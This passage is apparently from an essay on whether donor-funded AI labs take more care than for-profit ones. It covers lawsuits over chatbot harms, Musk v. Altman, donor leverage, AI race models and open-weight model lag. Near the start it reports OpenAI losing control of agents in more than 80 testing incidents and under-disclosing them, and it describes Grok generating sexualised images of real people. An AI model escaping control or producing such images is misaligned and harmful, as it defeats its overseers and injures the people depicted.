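Bonta sued both OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua, he alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had told the public about only 27. He wants a court to treat the company's practices as a public nuisance, order it to change them and make it give up any profits they produced. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem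 that every major lab had identified.

The suit asks for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, too little to deter anyone at OpenAI. If it counted a violation for every user whom OpenAI misled about safety, the total could be enormous, and the profits OpenAI had to surrender might be even larger.

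The Foundation is among the defendants, which shows that a nonprofit can face the same claims as a company. But a nonprofit that loses such a case pays with money meant for its charitable causes, so the loss may fall on patients waiting for medical research instead of the managers who took the risk.

### Deaths and sexual images

Chatbots have allegedly harmed some of their own users. Megan Garcia brought a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself in February 2024 after a long attachment to one of them. Character.AI later agreed to settle with her and other families for undisclosed sums. In 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI responded that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use.

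Users can leave, so in theory the market should protect them better than it protects strangers, but a distressed teenager may be no more able to leave than Hansmann's nursing-home residents. Families can sue, but they must persuade a court that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot, even though the user may already have been ill. There is no reliable count of the deaths to which chatbots have contributed, so the share of the harm that the settlements cover is unknown.

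Proof is even harder when the victim never used the product. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged dangers. The most prominent incident in the complaint is a shooting at Florida State University in which a student killed two people and wounded six, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Court documents showed that the gunman and ChatGPT had exchanged more than 270 messages. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible and says the chatbot only provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026).

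To link OpenAI to the deaths, Florida must show that ChatGPT's answers influenced what the gunman did, although he could have found the facts elsewhere. The state wants damages and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Its attorney general blames the profit motive, alleging that OpenAI put releasing products quickly ahead of users' safety. By November, at least eight states were suing the company over its chatbot.

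The Grok scandal is the simplest example of harm to strangers, because the chatbot made the harmful material itself. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The people in the photographs had no contract with xAI and no way to opt out. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

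At first xAI answered journalists' questions with an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". After Bonta opened an investigation, the company limited image generation to paying subscribers and added technical restrictions. Critics objected that it was now charging for the abuse. The estimates are of the number of images, not dollar losses, and there is no public record of xAI compensating the people in the images.

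### Do lawsuits and markets make labs careful?

Defenders of for-profit labs argue that unsafe products are bad for business. They lead to lawsuits, fines, higher insurance premiums and lost customers, and the shareholders, who stand to lose most from these, will insist on safety. Defenders usually cite cybersecurity as a precedent. Once data breaches became expensive, companies began to pay for protection, and a large industry grew up to sell it. On this view, liability can turn a lab's desire for profit into a reason for caution, but it may have less effect on a nonprofit because that desire is weaker.

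Share prices strengthen the argument. At the time of the break-in, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini thought its handling of the incident would probably affect the price. If investors come to expect an extra $1 billion in damages, the company loses about $1 billion in value immediately, years before any court rules. A nonprofit has no share price, although its donors may stop giving.

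American law can also make a lab pay strangers a great deal. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a suit by authors whose work it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The suit was unusually easy to bring because the authors had two advantages that the families of people killed in a shooting lack. They could identify the books from lists of files, and they did not have to prove how much they had lost, because copyright law sets minimum damages for each work.

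Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that labs may have some profit motive for safety if customers demand it or labs fear regulation, but warns that fierce competition may distort that incentive. One way to test the motive is to check whether labs added safeguards before the law required them. If the prospect of lawsuits were enough, labs should usually add safeguards before harm occurs.

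| Case | First legal pressure | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and teenagers | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | New safety features, after the lawsuit |
| ChatGPT and teenagers | The Raines' lawsuit, August 2025 | Parental controls, from September 2025, and later a tool to estimate users' ages |
| Grok's sexual images | Investigations by California and others, January 2026 | Limits on image generation, the same month |
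| Hugging Face break-in | Letter from a group of state attorneys general, 4 August 2026 | Partial fixes, 5–6 July; containment, 20 July; slower research and a security overhaul, August |

The first two cases suggest that lawsuits work, but late. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta welcomed the steps OpenAI took "in the wake of" the Raines' lawsuit. Parental controls were not new, and OpenAI could have introduced them before teenagers began confiding in ChatGPT. As early as May 2025, more than seven months before xAI imposed its limits, people had reported that Grok was undressing women in photographs.

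The Hugging Face case fits the pattern less well. OpenAI contained its agents two weeks before the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the other states wrote to it. The day after the letter, one of its engineers said at a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The letter is unlikely to have changed its plans that quickly. Later in August, OpenAI announced that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). By then it was planning a share sale and faced public criticism and possible lawsuits. The dates don't show which of these mattered most, but OpenAI did take its strongest measures after the break-in.

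The table is also a biased sample, because a precaution that works doesn't cause a scandal. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model only to selected partners, so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. It also refused a US government demand to remove safeguards from its models, with a $200 million contract at stake. No lawsuit forced either decision. Anthropic may have acted out of conviction, or because a reputation for safety helps it sell to cautious businesses, but a for-profit company took precautions before the law required them.

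Trouble at one lab sometimes leads others to check their own systems. Forlini reports that after the break-in, Anthropic investigated its own agents and found three unrelated cases of the same kind. But *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of labs loosening their rules instead. After families sued Character.AI over its romantic bots, Meta changed its own rules to allow explicit romantic role-play. OpenAI dropped restrictions on making images of real people, even though this made deepfakes easier.

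Liability may even discourage labs from studying the harm they do, since their own research could become evidence against them. Strauss and colleagues reviewed 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with risky uses such as medical advice, persuasion and misinformation, which the researchers attribute partly to the companies' commercial interests. But the share was only 6% at the universities, which have no shareholders. University researchers had less access to data on how people use the products, which may explain some of the neglect, but the small gap suggests that removing the profit motive doesn't by itself lead researchers to study these harms.

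Outside investigators can make harm easier to prove if labs give them access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave it more than a thousand complete transcripts and could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging labs from inviting future outside investigations, and that this affected some of its decisions about what to publish. It stands by its conclusions.

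## What do donors and nonprofit managers gain, and can donors insist on safety?

Since AI labs pay for only part of the harm they cause, how careful they are depends largely on what the people who fund and run them want. The argument for donor funding assumes that people with no claim on a lab's profits have little selfish reason to hurry, and that donors who want a careful lab can get one. OpenAI's history is a good test of both assumptions because many of its founders' emails, private notes and investments are public. They were disclosed in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, its best-known donor, brought against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

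### Rewards other than profit

The most common reward for a donor is a tax deduction. An American in the top federal income tax bracket who gives $10 million to charity can save up to about $3.5 million. Musk made some of his gifts to OpenAI through donor-advised funds, which let donors claim the deduction immediately and recommend later which charity gets the money. The deduction is the same whether the charity is careful or reckless, so it gives donors no reason to want a lab to release a model early.

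Donors also get public credit, sometimes before they have paid. At its launch in December 2015, OpenAI announced that its donors had committed $1 billion. It received about $133 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, according to its court filing (OpenAI, 2025). Managers also benefit from a charity's good name. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, one of the founders, told Musk that OpenAI would try to stay a nonprofit because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground".

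The wish to beat a rival encourages more haste. Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* also quotes a 2016 email in which Musk complained that Google's lab DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". A donor this worried about a rival may see three months of safety tests as a three-month head start for Google. The fear may be sincere and even public-spirited, but it gives the donor the same reason to hurry that a shareholder has.

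In 2017 the founders fought over who would control OpenAI. According to a timeline OpenAI published while it was fighting Musk in court, he demanded most of the shares in a planned for-profit, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Brockman and another founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk in an email that the plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work. Musk maintained that he wanted OpenAI to remain a charitable project. He also proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla, which would have paid for the research. Tesla's shareholders, the largest of whom was Musk, might then have gained a great deal from a lab that began as a charity.

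Brockman also thought about money while OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sent the case to trial, quotes his private notes. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that it would be nice "to be making the billions" and that the founders had been thinking about switching to a for-profit. He also thought it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk, so money was not his only concern. But the nondistribution constraint has much less effect on managers who expect their nonprofit to acquire a for-profit arm, because they may later receive shares for the work they do now.

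### Altman's other companies

Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI at the time of the trial, so his position helps show whether people without shares have anything to gain. But he owned more than $2 billion of shares in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). These included about $1.7 billion in the fusion power developer Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which is developing anti-ageing drugs.

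Altman's stake in Helion matters most here. He owns about a third of the company, which has no revenue, so a large customer could greatly raise the value of his shares. In 2024 Helion signed an agreement that gave OpenAI the chance to buy its power in future. Altman's stake in the chipmaker Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, although Cerebras had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI. If a slowdown at OpenAI took 1% off the value of both companies, Altman would lose about $17 million on Helion and $32,000 on Cerebras.

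A charity can usually buy from a manager's company if the price is fair, so the nondistribution constraint doesn't prevent such conflicts of interest. Managers normally handle them by recusing themselves, which means leaving the decision to others. According to GeekWire, Altman testified that he recused himself from the decision to go ahead with a deal and from the final approval of its terms. But in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to consider working with Helion, and had vouched for it. Recusal also works only for particular contracts. A chief executive can't step aside from every decision about how fast the lab should grow, and a faster-growing lab needs more power and chips.

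Other leaders have similar ties. Brockman disclosed stakes in Cerebras and Helion at the trial. Altman had also given him a share in the family office that manages Altman's money. Musk's adviser Jared Birchall thought this might make Brockman more loyal to Altman, according to The American Bazaar. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners who want stronger nonprofit control, reports that OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, also runs Sierra, which it describes as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner".

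A committee of the US House of Representatives has asked Altman for documents about OpenAI's handling of conflicts of interest, and ten Republican attorneys general have asked the financial regulator to look into those conflicts. The disclosures show that someone who owns no shares in a lab can still have a very large financial interest in its growth, though they don't show that anyone's holdings ever sped up a release.

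Donors can have outside financial interests too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded many AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another major donor to AI safety, also invested. Such a donor might pay a nonprofit to test AI models while owning part of a company that the results could help or hurt. Moskovitz has pledged to give away most of his fortune, so charities would probably receive most of any profit. This makes the motive less selfish, but donors who plan to give their profits away may still want them to be large.

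### Do nonprofits end up pleasing their funders?

Managers who depend on donors have a reason to do whatever will win the next gift. They may choose projects that a funder likes, avoid criticising the funder's other interests, or present weak results as promising. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which advises Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on their giving, has acknowledged this danger. It wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, that it often avoids providing too much of an organisation's income. A grantee that depends on one funder may answer mainly to that funder, and if the funder's advice is bad, the grantee may have no other advice to balance it.

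Defenders of donor funding can reply that a lab should please its funder if the funder wants safety. Shareholders and donors both have influence over managers, but a shareholder might press for an early release while a donor presses for more tests. Open Philanthropy did want safety, and hoped to increase research on preventing AI from causing harm, both at OpenAI and elsewhere.

Yet Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI because it wanted to work closely with an organisation advancing the most capable AI, and it expected such labs to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A lab could therefore attract donors who cared about safety by having some of the most advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's reasoning may have been right, but a manager who wanted a similar grant would have had a reason to build more capable models as well as safer ones.

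A donor's influence also depends on how easily the lab can replace the donor's money. In September 2017 Musk told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they made a firm commitment to stay. They assured him that they still supported the nonprofit, but he still ended his quarterly gifts of $5 million and, until 2020, paid only for its offices. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, as much as Musk's quarterly gifts would have provided in 50 years. Threatening to withhold donations works best on a lab without investors, but frontier labs have the strongest reasons to seek them.

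### What the law lets a donor do

Suppose a donor gives a lab $10 million, believing it will test its models thoroughly, and the lab then skips the tests. Under the traditional rule, the donor can complain or stop giving but can't sue, because it is the state attorney general's job to enforce the charity's purpose. The rule protects charities from lawsuits by everyone who disagrees with them, but it also means that probably nobody will enforce that purpose if the attorney general doesn't.

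A donor who attaches conditions has a better chance. In a 2005 case, a California court allowed a foundation to sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles. Under the terms of the gift, the money would go to another medical school if the university broke them. Giving a hospital money specifically for medical research can also create a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose, though giving it money for whatever it needs does not.

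OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts had no such conditions. It also argued that he had given up control of the money in exchange for tax benefits, and that he hadn't given it to OpenAI directly, since it had passed through the donor-advised funds and another charity. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument about intermediaries because accepting it would have made many charitable gifts much harder to enforce. She ruled that Musk could sue as the donor, and left for trial the question of whether he had attached conditions.

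Musk said he had attached two conditions: OpenAI would be open source, meaning it would share its technology freely, and it would stay a nonprofit. Neither condition would have required it to test anything. Donors who wanted an enforceable promise of safety would have to put one in writing, such as a promise to test each model for at least three months before release. But three months might be far too short for one model and unnecessarily long for another. A more flexible promise to be careful would be easier for the lab to accept but harder for a court to enforce.

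### Musk v. Altman

Sources disagree about how much Musk gave. He originally claimed more than $44 million, the figure in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). By January 2026, after the two sides exchanged evidence, Gonzalez Rogers put it at about $38 million. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk stated the same figure under oath. The lower figure is more reliable because it is based on payment records. It includes $12.7 million for office rent, so the rent doesn't explain the difference.

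Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, after withdrawing an earlier suit in state court. By the time of the trial, his two main claims were that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a profit-making business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove both men from their posts, undo OpenAI's restructuring and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. An expert witness for Musk traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, or about $3,500 for every dollar he gave.

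The trial lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm as long as he could control it, and that he sued only after starting a rival, xAI. They also argued that his donations came with "no strings attached", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026).

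The outcome depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, about the breach of trust. He had three years to sue, so his claim was too late if that was before August 2021. The table shows how OpenAI changed and what Musk did at the time.

| Date | What happened at OpenAI | Musk's response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sent Musk proposed terms for a for-profit arm | None |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced the capped-profit company | Asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
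| September 2020 | News broke that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model | Wrote that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion | Says he learned the full extent of the change around this time |

Musk had some reason to say he hadn't known everything. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman had also told him about the size of the limit on their profits or about OpenAI's transfer of nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had asked colleagues in 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

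On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge didn't have to follow the advisory jury's finding, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI's leaders had broken it. The verdict and Brockman's notes both leave open whether OpenAI kept its promises.

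Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that an appeal may be difficult because appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and substantial evidence supported this one. No ruling had been reported by early December.

The case shows how hard it is for a donor to challenge a gradual change. If Musk had sued over the 2019 announcement, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit was still in control and that nobody had yet been harmed. When he sued after the change had become obvious, the jury thought he had waited too long. Donors would face the same problem if a lab slowly cut back its safety testing, which outsiders would find even harder to notice than a new company or a billion-dollar investment.

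Few donors would have gone as far as Musk did, because they would have had to pay years of legal bills with no prospect of getting the money back. Any damages would have gone to the nonprofit. Musk was extremely rich and owned a competitor that stood to gain if he won. California's attorney general, who didn't need to prove that he had a right to sue, declined to join the case, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He and Delaware's attorney general had instead negotiated conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

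### A seat on the board

Open Philanthropy tried to influence OpenAI through a grant that came with a board seat. The 2017 grant paid $10 million a year for three years, which made up more than a fifth of all donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board and shared responsibility for overseeing safety and governance with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage safety research. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money itself.

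The grant was for OpenAI's general support, so it would probably have given Open Philanthropy a weaker legal claim than Musk's. But a director can ask questions, see internal documents and vote before a decision takes effect, while a donor who sues usually does so afterwards. Musk had these powers too, as co-chair of the board, until he resigned in February 2018. After that he depended largely on what Altman and mutual acquaintances chose to tell him.

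It is hard to tell what Open Philanthropy's seat achieved. In a January 2023 interview, Patel's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky said that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had been important and beneficial, but he didn't name a decision he had changed. He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare for its dangers, but thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about those dangers than the company that would have taken its place. He may be right, but that comparison is about OpenAI as a whole and is weak evidence of what the grant added.

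Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI set up the capped-profit company and accepted Microsoft's first $1 billion. He could not have blocked either decision alone, though he may have influenced the terms. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021.

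Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors, a majority of the board, dismissed Altman, but a staff revolt brought him back and she lost her seat.

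## Does publishing research cancel the benefit by helping rivals?

A company that finds a cheaper way to train AI models has a financial reason to keep it secret. A nonprofit has no profits to protect, so it may publish the method to advance science or to give its researchers credit. Less careful rivals can then use it. While the nonprofit spends three months testing its new model, one of them may release something similar without the tests. Publishing also shrinks the nonprofit's lead, which leaves it less time to spend on safety without falling behind.

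If published research often helps rivals, a donor-funded lab could be very careful and still leave the world no safer. This objection depends on two doubtful assumptions: that nonprofits publish more than companies do, and that rivals would be much slower without the nonprofits' papers.

Openness here means publishing research, code or model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, alter it and pass it on. A lab can also disclose its safety methods, the risks it has found or how it makes decisions, while keeping everything else secret.

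### What is it safe to share?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) considered each kind of openness separately. He thought sharing science and code would mostly do good in the short run, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He worried about the last stage of a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most things. If all labs have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.

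Bostrom imagined that a method of controlling an AI takes six months to build and test once everything else works. A lab with a year's lead could spend those six months and still be first, but a lab with a one-month lead could do so only if it were willing to let someone else go first. Safeguards that make an AI less useful raise the same problem. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a lab that is far ahead can use it without being overtaken. The more labs there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

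He was less worried that openness would speed up AI research as a whole. His best guess was that a lab that gave away its discoveries would speed it up a little, but he could imagine it slowing research down. Free discoveries make it harder for companies to earn money from similar work, so they may invest less in it. He cited Saint-Paul's 2003 growth model, in which philanthropic research sometimes drives out so much commercial research that progress slows. Donors who want more time for safety work might welcome a slowdown.

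Bostrom thought openness about safety methods "seems unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. If a nonprofit finds a reliable way to stop a model from helping people break into computer networks, it should want careless companies to copy the method. He also favoured openness about a lab's goals and governance, since rivals who expect to share in the benefits of its success have less reason to rush. Openness about what a lab's models can do, and what it expects them to do next, helps governments and the public prepare but may also make rivals hurry.

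AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna argued in *Clopen AI* (2016) that papers are less dangerous than code because it is hard to rebuild a system from a paper alone. She suggested that labs could publish the code that defines an AI's objective and withhold the code that achieves it. Outsiders could then check the objective without being able to run the system. This would be harder with today's language models, which learn much of their behaviour from training data instead of a written objective.

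### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the worry about a close race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

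A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, so e measures how much it minds another team winning. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that five teams have e = 1, that μ = 1, and that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each then has a 20% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point. The gain from winning instead of a rival is s × e, because the rival's AI would also have worked only with probability s. Against this, the team faces one more point of disaster risk in the 20% of cases in which it wins. With any number of teams, the gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n. This gives

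s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

For the five teams, s is 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 0.8. If they minded losing half as much (e = 0.5), s would double to 0.4 and the risk would fall to 0.6. Adding a sixth team would then raise the risk to 0.67, because with more rivals each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2. If neither knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose complete safety and the risk is 0. If each knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful, but a weak one takes risks because it would otherwise have little chance of winning. The risk is then 0.33. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A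 leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because any more would tempt the other team to overtake it by taking risks. The overall risk is then 0.42.

These results are about knowing how capable a rival is, not how to copy it. A lab can announce a test score without explaining how it reached that score. To see what copying might do, we can shrink the gaps between the teams. Only the gaps affect who wins, so if published research raised the weakest possible team halfway to the strongest, the effect would be the same as halving μ. Armstrong and colleagues did not use their model this way, but their formulas give the results in the table for two teams with e = 1.

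| What each team knows | Risk of disaster if μ = 2 | Risk of disaster if μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only its own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Both teams' capabilities | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Copying makes the race much more dangerous in every row. But publishing may also make labs less hostile to one another, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries as one way to build trust. When nobody knows any team's capability, safety depends on μ divided by e, so if publishing halved both the gaps and the hostility, the two effects would cancel. Publishing would reduce the risk if it reduced hostility proportionally more than it reduced the gaps, unless it also let new teams join the race.

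A donor-funded lab might have a low e, because it has no profits to lose if another careful lab wins. But it could still care who wins. In 2015 Altman told Musk that he wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first, which implies an e well above 0.

The model also can't show what one nonprofit does in a race against for-profits, because Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e. A lab that minded losing less would presumably choose more safety and win less often. Only the winner's safety counts in the model, so the lab's extra care would make no difference if it lost. Its rivals might respond to a less aggressive competitor by becoming more careful, or they might take advantage of it.

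### What if the leader can lose?

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, but research is rarely that predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck also affects who wins. The racers are two states developing a dangerous military technology, but they face the same choice between safety and speed.

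They add a number, m, for how decisive a small lead is. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

When m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning the race. A lead of 0.1 raises the leader's chance to 55% if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. Cutting corners therefore gains little when m is low, so both states are careful.

Making capabilities public has two opposing effects in this model. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to get ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the first effect is stronger when m is below about 6, so making capabilities public is safer than letting each state know only its own. Above that value, making them public is more dangerous, as in the race of two teams with μ = 2. Complete ignorance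 is at least as safe as private knowledge for every m, but a real lab can hardly avoid learning something about its own abilities.

Both effects occurred during the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders boasted about them, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have made the rush look unnecessary. But when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, everyone could see that the two countries were closely matched, and the United States sped up its space programme.

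Nobody has measured m for AI. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI labs regularly publish what their models can do and still invest significantly in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict. This may mean that a small lead in AI is less decisive than Armstrong and colleagues assumed, though labs could have other reasons to spend on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

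They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because some of the danger depends on the other's actions, and the overall risk rises. This version is closer to the AI industry, where a lab that comes second still releases its model. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related paper that models rivalry between great powers, finds that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If that is also true of AI labs, announcing a test score does little harm, but publishing the method behind it could do a lot by helping rivals catch up.

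### OpenAI's retreat from openness

A lab could try to get the benefits of openness without the dangers by publishing while advanced AI is far off and stopping when it gets close. Bostrom thought this might work, because anything published early would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. But a lab that can stop sharing whenever it likes hasn't committed to sharing. Musk hoped OpenAI would put AI in so many hands that no small group could dominate everyone else, and a promise OpenAI could withdraw at the critical moment would not achieve that.

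OpenAI's leaders were considering this course within weeks of its launch. In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. It linked this policy to its nonprofit status, which left it free to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders".

On 2 January 2016, according to UPI (2024), Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Brockman to propose that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought OpenAI's name required it to share AI's benefits, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup", according to the copy OpenAI later published.

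Sutskever explained his reason in a longer version of the email, available on Internal Tech Emails, a website that collects such documents. He was responding to an article about what might happen if AI suddenly became far more capable. He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Critics now make the same objection to open donor-funded labs, and Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted it when OpenAI had no investors.

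OpenAI soon made a similar statement on its website, while it was still a nonprofit with about 60 staff. It said it would not keep information private "for private benefit", but expected to keep some technologies private for safety.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. It published a smaller version and a paper about the method. By August two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own version of the full model with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Keeping the weights secret had delayed a copy by only about six months because OpenAI had already explained most of what a competent imitator needed to know.

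In March 2023, OpenAI revealed much less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. Its technical report left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at that point, and that OpenAI's original openness had been a mistake.

The 2016 email is evidence that investors weren't the only reason for OpenAI's secrecy, although it had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft by then. Secrecy protects a lab's lead whether the lab wants to use that lead for safety tests or for selling subscriptions, and OpenAI could sincerely have wanted both. The GPT-2 decision is just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI made it a month before announcing the capped-profit company. It had no major investor at the time, but its leaders had been discussing a for-profit arm for well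 over a year.

### How quickly do rivals catch up?

If secrecy gave the leading labs a long head start, a lab that published everything would give up a large advantage. One way to estimate that head start is to measure how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open model's weights became public a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Several earlier models fell in the same range, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from another Chinese company, which was 130 days behind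 in 2025.

Open-weight models usually trail the frontier by more in hacking than in general ability. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI reported an average gap of four months since January 2026. For hacking, Barry (2026) calculated a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

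| Source | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
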